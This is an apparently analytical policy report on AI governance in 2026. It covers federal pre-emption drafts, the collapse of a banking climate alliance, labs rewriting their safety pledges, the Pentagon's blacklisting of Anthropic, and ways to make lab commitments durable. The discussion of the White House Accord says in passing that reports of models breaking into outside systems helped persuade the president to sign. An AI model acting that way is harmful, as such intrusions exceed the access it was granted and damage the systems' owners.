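| Senate draft, September 2026 | A legal duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Federal power to block a model, with a court's agreement | Overrides some laws |

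Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the House draft. It would also put existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The freeze would cover state laws on how companies develop AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That would include most of SB 53. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Although Trahan co-wrote the draft, her fellow House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

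The Senate draft, described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give the government more power over labs than any of the three states has taken. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, was weaker. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required model evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web covered the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

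In 2025 supporters of pre-emption offered almost nothing in return, but every 2026 draft in the table includes a federal safeguard. New evidence of what AI models can do explains part of this change. The state laws probably helped too, because they gave companies a reason to want a single national rule and gave safety advocates something to trade. A state law can therefore be useful even if Congress eventually overrides it, as long as the federal replacement is at least as strong.

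If a federal law sets a ceiling that overrides state laws, a president can later make the only safeguard ineffective by stopping a federal agency from testing models or publishing the results. With state laws still in force, California's attorney general could act even then. A three-year freeze on state laws passed in early 2027 would last into 2030, a year into the next presidency. Congress could avoid this risk by making the federal law a floor that states can exceed, or by letting states enforce it themselves.

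Smith et al. (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the state laws to continue after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but think a federal standard is also possible. Democrats will be able to block pre-emption they dislike, and Trump can veto a federal law that does not pre-empt the states. Each side therefore has something to offer the other, though either may wait for the 2028 election.

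### Whether state laws deepen the label

Of 25 Democratic-led governments, 24 departed fully from the federal vaccine advice, while only three Republican-led ones did. This split is weaker evidence than it seems that state action makes a safeguard more partisan, because the party gap on school mandates had opened years earlier and the states were reacting to a federal change that Trump's appointees had made. If Democratic governors had done nothing, the advice would have been less divided by party, but only because everyone would have had the weaker version.

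California's car rules acquired a party label because of what they covered as well as which state wrote them. The state's waiver had support from both parties for decades while it was mostly about smog. It became a target when California used it to regulate greenhouse gases and then to phase out petrol cars, while Trump was campaigning against electric ones. The state's name may have made the rules easier to attack, because a Republican can criticise "California's rules" in a speech without explaining what they are.

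AI is at an earlier stage, and the even split among sponsors suggests that publishing safety plans is not yet identified with either party in the states. A law in a Republican state such as Utah would do more to keep it that way than another in a Democratic-controlled state. The White House has made such a law harder to pass. Axios reported in February 2026 that the administration had told Utah's legislators it opposed their transparency bill, although Republicans had written it. A federal freeze would have a similar effect, stopping Republican states from passing such laws while the best-known examples still come from California, New York and Illinois.

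## What makes companies drop or keep voluntary commitments under political pressure?

California can fine an AI company that breaks its own safety framework, but the company still decides what the framework promises and can rewrite it. Most other company commitments have no law behind them. A company may drop a promise because of political pressure, because of competition, or because the promise was badly designed. Outsiders struggle to tell these causes apart because a company that gives in to a politician will rarely admit it, as with Meta's retreat from fact-checking in 2025.

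### A climate pledge by nearly 150 banks

Banks faced political pressure over voluntary commitments before AI companies did. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

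In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks. Their theory was that the pledge broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because the banks were agreeing to lend less to oil and coal companies. No court ruled that the alliance had broken the law, but a lawsuit could have lasted years, and some Republican states were already refusing to do business with banks they accused of boycotting fossil fuels.

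Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election, and the other five big US banks had followed by early January. Departures spread from the United States to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025), and Singapore Law Watch links them to fear of antitrust lawsuits. The alliance loosened its rules to keep its remaining members, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in summer 2025. In August its leaders proposed replacing membership with voluntary guidance. Members then voted to close the alliance, and it shut down on October 3, 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025).

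A joint pledge is easier to attack than separate ones because opponents can use one legal argument against every company on the membership list. The antitrust argument also works only against an agreement between competitors, so it does not apply to a bank that decides by itself to stop financing coal.

Each departure also makes the next one easier. Climate campaigners direct most of their criticism at the first bank to leave, and later departures get little public notice. The remaining members get more attention from politicians and may lose clients to the banks that have left.

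The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978. Suppose ten banks belong to an alliance. One will leave as soon as a politician complains, another once one bank has left, a third once two have left, and so on. All ten leave, although nine would have stayed if the first had. If the second bank had waited for two departures instead of one, only the first would have left. A collapse is therefore weak evidence that most members had stopped believing in the pledge.

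Most of the American banks kept their own targets at first. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero goals, while the other five large banks still had theirs in March 2025. But the Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers those targets too weak and notes that banks have kept putting money into new fossil fuel projects. Banks can easily keep targets that restrict them little, and some may have welcomed a reason to leave the alliance.

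A similar group for asset managers suspended its work after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025. The group survived, but in October 2025 it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Government's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

### What the AI companies promised

Before the White House Accord of September 2026, AI companies had made two main sets of joint promises, one to Joe Biden's White House and one at an international summit in Seoul.

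| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 |
| Testing | Internal and outside testing before release | Assessment of severe risks throughout a model's life |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Similar |
| Openness | Public reports on what models can do; marks on AI-generated sound and images | A published safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 |
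| Stopping | No promise | No development or release of a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the limits it has set |
| Monitoring | None | None |

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies to make voluntary commitments to the White House what they had done to keep them. It found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but little outside oversight. A fuller audit a year later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero on protecting model weights.

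A company that scored zero may have protected its models well but published nothing about it. According to the audit, much of this uncertainty comes from the promises' vague wording and from the White House's failure to set up a way to monitor them. The audit cannot show whether companies did less after Trump returned to office, because nobody had scored them by the same method before then.

The Seoul deadline is a better test of how the change of president affected companies, because it fell three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first frameworks that February, around the time of JD Vance's speech against "hand-wringing" about safety at the Paris summit. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If the new administration had frightened companies away from safety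 promises, these four could easily have let the deadline pass, as several other signatories did.

### How the labs rewrote their policies

Several labs have since weakened what they promised. These are the clearest changes:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | No work on weapons, or on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of forbidden uses |
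| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | Release only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic's safety framework, February 2026 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind | No promise to pause alone; regular risk reports, some with outside review |

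Google DeepMind's framework has a condition like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version, the lab wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and still keep stricter safeguards than the rival. But if every lab may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful lab greatly influences the others.

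Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because the promise to pause was the best-known part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open.

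Anthropic's main argument for narrowing its safety pledge was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quotes a board member who opposed "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

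Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would face competition. But pausing as promised might have achieved little if several rivals of similar ability had carried on.

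Political pressure explains this change poorly. Hardly any politicians had attacked the promise to pause, and few voters had heard of it. Anthropic published the new policy on February 24, the day its chief executive received an ultimatum from the Pentagon. But that dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and the company can hardly have written the policy in a day. Politics probably had an indirect influence, because the Trump administration opposed federal laws that would have bound every lab and made a pause much less damaging for any one of them.

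Some rewrites are mainly technical. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as a model's ability to change people's political views, as a danger under its framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September, under the same president, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was conceding to Republicans who disliked efforts against misinformation. The two labs seem to have disagreed about where to handle the problem. Google's change to its AI principles is harder to explain. It came two weeks after the inauguration, but the company cited global competition for leadership in AI and had been seeking more military work for years.

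### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In the week that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic kept a different commitment under much more direct political pressure. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI rather than a person decides to kill.

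That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

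On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, and stop the rest of the government from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

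Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. In early March he formalized the designation under two laws. The Jerusalem Post noted that no American company had publicly received this designation before.

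### The government's case

The administration's best argument is that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would hardly have limited the Pentagon, but one could also argue that Anthropic would have given up little by dropping them.

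Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also had a practical worry that a company that objected to an operation might change how the next version of its model behaved. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions, which would be a serious problem in combat. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the operation.

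All this would be a good reason to buy from another company, but it does not explain why a shipbuilding contractor should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, or why the housing finance regulator needed to drop it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

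| | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for military systems, which refers to an "adversary" | A broader 2018 law, which refers to "any person" |
| Does a company need a hostile motive to count as a risk? | Yes | No |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the military has installed it | Yes, by how it trains each new version |
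| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation upheld |

The difference between the laws explains only part of this. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. In its own case, it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by a Republican president, dissented. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

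Some of the evidence supports each court's view of the government's motive. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, and he would presumably have left Anthropic alone if it had agreed. But Lin pointed out that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Weeks later, the government was discussing how to use Mythos. Officials who truly feared sabotage are unlikely to have done either. Anthropic's refusal probably set off the punishment, while the wish to make an example of a "woke" company explains why the punishment went so far beyond the Pentagon's own contracts.

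In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by mid-November, when Clearinghouse last updated its record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

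### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept both restrictions. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before its planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Several things made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was a small part of its revenue, although the wider ban threatened much more. The company had also made safety central to its identity, and told the court that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic for that reason would have noticed if it gave in. The restrictions were also narrow, and most people can understand an objection to mass surveillance without knowing anything about AI.

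The public does not seem to have strongly associated Anthropic with one party either, since Republicans and Democrats gave it nearly equal ratings in May. Clearinghouse's record of the case includes briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the conservative magazine National Review disputed the administration's claim to have won an early stage of the case. Many conservatives had their own reasons to fear a government that can ruin a company for refusing its terms.

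Yet the restrictions no longer constrain the Pentagon, because it has other suppliers. OpenAI made a new deal with it after the dispute, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but Amodei told his staff its protections were "safety theater". By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems relied on it, and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

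The restrictions were fragile even before the dispute because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use. A company can therefore keep its commitment under political attack and still lose the safeguard that the commitment was meant to provide. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment. That threat may influence other companies more than Anthropic's resistance does.

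### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon but still drew criticism from people who thought it had given way elsewhere. On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

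The signers rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants to speed up AI development. The list also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them "a rare coalition".

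The wording helps explain how they could all sign, since people who want stricter safeguards can object to the weakened pledges and those who dislike regulation can object to the lobbying. One word is unfair, at least about the February change, which Anthropic announced in a public post and newspapers covered the same week.

This statement makes it harder for a company to drop a safeguard, whereas political attacks usually make safeguards harder to keep. It criticises Anthropic for failing to live up to its own promises, and its timing puts the criticism in front of investors. Labs that never promised to pause did not face a similar campaign. A company watching this could decide to keep its promises or to make fewer of them. It is too early to know which conclusion the other labs have drawn.

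### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Anthropic dropped its promise on the grounds that pausing alone would achieve little. The labs could instead pause together, but that would expose them to the legal argument that helped break up the banking alliance.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. If rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products for the same money, a kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

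The subscribers may have trouble proving their claim, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that competitors who behave alike have not necessarily made one. Public statements by several executives that a slowdown would be wise are weaker evidence than a signed membership list, which the banking alliance had. But even a weak case can discourage a company from cooperating with rivals when its lawyers have to approve every meeting, and the banks left their alliance without any court having ruled against it.

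Private customers brought this suit, whereas Republican officials led the campaign against the banks. The administration also has no obvious stake in the suit, so a lab could face this kind of pressure under a president of either party.

The labs disagree about how much antitrust law prevents them from working together on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work doesn't have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about it in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which a later administration could withdraw.

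## How can an AI lab frame and write a commitment that lasts?

A lab whose lawyers won't let it coordinate with rivals can still decide how to word and structure its own commitments. The wording affects who is likely to attack a commitment, and the structure affects what the lab would lose by dropping it. Nobody has yet followed a large set of lab commitments through several changes of government, so advice on either point rests on a few cases, experience in other industries and a good deal of reasoning.

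### Choosing the words

People who work on AI safety tend to advise labs to name a specific harm, use the language of security or engineering, keep tests for catastrophic risks separate from disputes over bias and speech, and find supporters in both parties.

If a lab promises "responsible AI", its opponents can decide what that means, much as many conservatives decided that "safety" meant censorship. A promise to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder to misread, and a politician who attacks it has to explain why the lab should stop testing.

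The White House Accord of September 2026 is an example of engineering language. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers, in much the same terms accountants use: controls on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order, yet he signed an accord under which companies are asked to monitor their models' "alignment", researchers' word for whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. Reports of models breaking into outside systems probably did more to persuade him than the wording did, but the wording let him sign something that didn't sound like Biden's order.

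A lab can keep catastrophic risks separate from disputes over speech by writing one policy on weapons and loss of control and another on how its chatbot handles politics, with different people in charge of each. A dispute over a chatbot's answer about immigration then doesn't have to affect the tests for weapons risks. But some dangers fit neither policy. A model that could manipulate millions of voters raises both speech and security concerns, and a lab that wants to avoid controversy may leave this danger out of both policies.

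Experiments on party cues suggest that the most useful endorser comes from the party people expect to object. A lab would do best to find such endorsers before a dispute starts, because few politicians will contradict their own president once he has taken a side.

### A new name for the same agenda

Leicht thinks much of this advice misses the real problem, because a new name works only as a sign of a new agenda. He imagines a lobbyist who was head of AI safety for years and returns to Congress as head of AI security with the same proposals. Congressional staff will soon recognise him and ask what has changed, and he can hardly say that "security" sounds better to Republicans. Leicht argues that advocates who want to appeal to both parties first have to decide which of their 2023 proposals they would give up.

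The return of federal testing in 2026 mostly supports him. The Trump administration renamed Biden's policy and also changed its agenda, narrowing the tests to hacking and keeping the results secret. If a lab adopts the language of security, officials may ask it to stop publishing its results too.

Leicht's other argument, that a cause gains more from a party's backing than from neutrality, is stronger for laws than for company commitments. A party can pass a law and later block its repeal, but a party out of power can do much less for a company. Democrats, for example, could not stop the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic. A lab also has to sell to governments of both parties, so it has good reason to want a neutral commitment even if it hopes one party will champion a law. But if neither party cares about a commitment, nobody may notice when the lab drops it, and something other than politics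 has to deter the lab from doing so.

### What makes leaving expensive

Suppose a test costs a lab $10 million for each new model, mostly in delay. If skipping the test costs only $3 million in lost sales after some bad press, the lab will probably skip it one day. If skipping it also lets customers cancel contracts worth $50 million, the test is safe from ordinary budget cuts and an impatient product manager, but not from a government that threatens to cut off $1 billion in business. Like these contracts, most of the devices available to a lab protect a commitment against temptation much better than against a determined president.

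Reputation alone is a fairly weak way to hold a lab to its commitments. Companies that abandon voluntary commitments look untrustworthy to regulators, employees and the public, as a reader who has studied such commitments in other industries argues in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. But this penalty shrinks as broken promises become common, since the next lab to break one will surprise fewer people.

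#### Law and contracts

The same commenter mentions liability for deceptive advertising, which can make a company's public promises legally binding. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook accepted an order to keep them, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. California's SB 53 is more direct, since it lets the state fine a lab that doesn't follow its published safety framework. But these laws punish a lab for breaking a promise and seldom for making a weak one, so its lawyers have a reason to make the next version of its commitment vaguer. How strictly the FTC enforces such promises also depends on who appoints its members.

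A commitment can also gain legal weight as more companies adopt it. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how the methods companies develop to keep their promises become normal practice, which courts can then use to judge whether another company was negligent. If most labs test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a lab that doesn't will have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. However, a negligence suit can only come after someone has been harmed, and the victim must show that the missing test contributed to the harm.

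If a lab puts a commitment in a contract, the other party can enforce it or at least claim damages. But the other party may want the safeguard gone. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon included limits on military use, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove them. Private customers such as hospitals and banks are less likely to make such a demand, and elections don't change who runs them.

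Governments could instead support safeguards by refusing to buy from labs that fail an audit. OpenAI proposed something similar in its plan for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's audits and "procurement gate" depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't state. For example, someone has to define what counts as passing before an agency can refuse to buy from a lab that failed. A purchasing rule also lasts only as long as the government wants it, because a new administration can change what its agencies require of suppliers.

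#### Charters and trusts

A charter or trust makes a commitment harder to drop by requiring more people to agree. Anthropic created a trust whose members own no shares in the company and gave it the power to eventually choose a majority of the board. A chief executive who wants to drop a commitment then has to persuade directors whom investors did not pick.

These arrangements give certain people the power to decide without fixing what they decide. Anthropic's trust already existed in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Formal control can fail when staff and investors oppose a decision, as happened at OpenAI. The non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within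 five days.

#### Outside auditors

If a lab with an auditor drops a safeguard, it must either accept a bad report or dismiss the auditor, and outsiders can draw conclusions from either. The six companies that signed the Accord agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised a timetable for technical controls by that date and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, points out that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

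An auditor paid by the lab it audits also has a conflict of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it, and it approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. To prevent this in AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a lab and its auditor. It also recommends standard terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient firm, and a separate body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

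Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the lab's own statements and examine the lab as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is technically feasible yet. A lab can therefore pass an honest audit in 2026 while hiding something important.

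#### Insurance and technical standards

An insurer can charge a lab more, or refuse to cover it, if the lab stops testing. Fortune (2025) notes as precedents that UL, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry, and that car insurers developed crash-test standards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, hopes to do the same for AI products with its own standard, AIUC-1. Once buyers ask for a certificate by name, a company that drops the practices the certificate requires loses sales as well as insurance.

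So far the insurance industry has largely moved the other way. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard insurance forms introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies come up for renewal. Trout, who works for the start-up behind AIUC-1, writes that such exclusions create opportunities for other insurers, but leaves open whether supply will meet demand. Supply could well meet demand for cover against ordinary losses, such as when a chatbot gives customers wrong prices.

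Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Insurers can price car crashes because they have records of millions of them, but they have no such record of epidemics started with an AI model's help. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurance is therefore weakest as a reason for a lab to keep its safeguards against catastrophes, which are the ones that matter most.

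Technical standards can work without an insurer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that 12 companies' policies share several parts, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting a release. If these became a shared standard, it would be easy to spot a lab that left one out. But companies may agree on whatever most of them already do, and then take years to update the standard.

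#### Staff and systems

The mercury limits lasted partly because power companies had already bought the equipment. AI labs have made some similar investments. Anthropic says its policy on biological and chemical weapons led it to develop classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 and has kept improving them. Anthropic has already paid to develop the classifiers, so removing them would save only their running costs.

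Unlike a scrubber on a chimney, which is either there or not, a classifier can be made more permissive with a small change that no outsider sees. Safety staff are even easier to remove. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders had resigned.

### One commitment in three versions

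The differences are easier to see in a single commitment, such as a promise to test before release whether models can help with biological weapons. The texts and numbers below are invented, and the comparison rests on reasoning alone, since nobody has compared such versions through a change of government.

A values statement might be one sentence long:

> We are committed to ensuring that our models never contribute to the creation of biological weapons.

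A measurable procedure would follow the form of an "if-then" commitment, in which a lab says in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a certain ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a detailed walkthrough of one, about a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A short version might read:

> Before we release a model more capable than our last, we will test its knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using a published set of tests. If the model matches specialists on more than half of them, we will not release it until our safeguards stop at least 95% of dangerous requests in a trial by outside testers. We will publish the results within 30 days of release.

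An audited contract would keep that procedure and add:

> An outside auditor will confirm each step before release. If we release a model without that confirmation, business customers may cancel and recover three months' fees. We may replace the auditor only after a three-year term, or for misconduct with the consent of our independent directors. The auditor may tell customers if we refuse it access.

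| | Values statement | Measurable procedure | Audited contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attack it? | Hardly anyone | Politicians who say that testing helps China; scientists who doubt the tests | The same people, and anyone who distrusts the auditor |
| Who would defend it? | Hardly anyone | The lab's testers; researchers who use the results | Also customers, the auditor and the independent directors |
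| What would dropping it cost? | Almost nothing | Embarrassment, and possibly a fine if it is in the lab's published framework | Also refunds, lost contracts and an awkward statement from the auditor |

The values statement is the most likely to survive on paper, but a lab could hollow it out by closing its whole biology team while leaving the sentence on its website. The statement would also be hard to enforce, because courts tend to treat such vague statements as ordinary corporate boasting.

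The measurable procedure gives opponents more to attack, including the 95% figure and the choice of tests, but without such specifics nobody would have anything to defend. An outsider can check whether the lab published its results on time, and a journalist can write a story if it didn't.

The audited contract gives more people something to lose if the lab drops the test. If business customers pay $100 million a month, an unconfirmed release could cost the lab up to $300 million. The actual loss would probably be far lower, because many customers would want the new model and wouldn't use their right to cancel. If customers who account for a tenth of the revenue cancelled, the lab would lose $30 million. An automatic refund would be stronger, but few labs would agree to one.

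Defence officials would also have less reason to object to this test than to Anthropic's limits on military use, because the test restricts when a lab can release a model and puts no conditions on how the Pentagon uses it afterwards. A president in a hurry to beat China could still object to the delay.

If audited contracts turned out to last longer, that would not prove that the contract was the cause. A lab willing to sign one probably already cares more about the test, and might have kept the test without one.

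### Changing a commitment without hiding a retreat

All these devices can also hold a lab to a bad commitment. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, its models were basically chat programs, but they can now browse the web and run code. A lab tied to tests designed for a chat program would keep paying for those tests while missing newer dangers. Brundage and colleagues note that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

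Biology tests have been especially disappointing. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick ones, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The threshold in the measurable procedure above would have the same problem. A strict commitment can also distort how a lab interprets the evidence, because having to stop work if a test shows danger gives it a strong reason to treat an unclear result as reassuring.

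A lab may also act cautiously without promising to. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. This is a point in favour of flexibility, but nobody outside the company could have relied on the delay, and nobody can hold the company to it.

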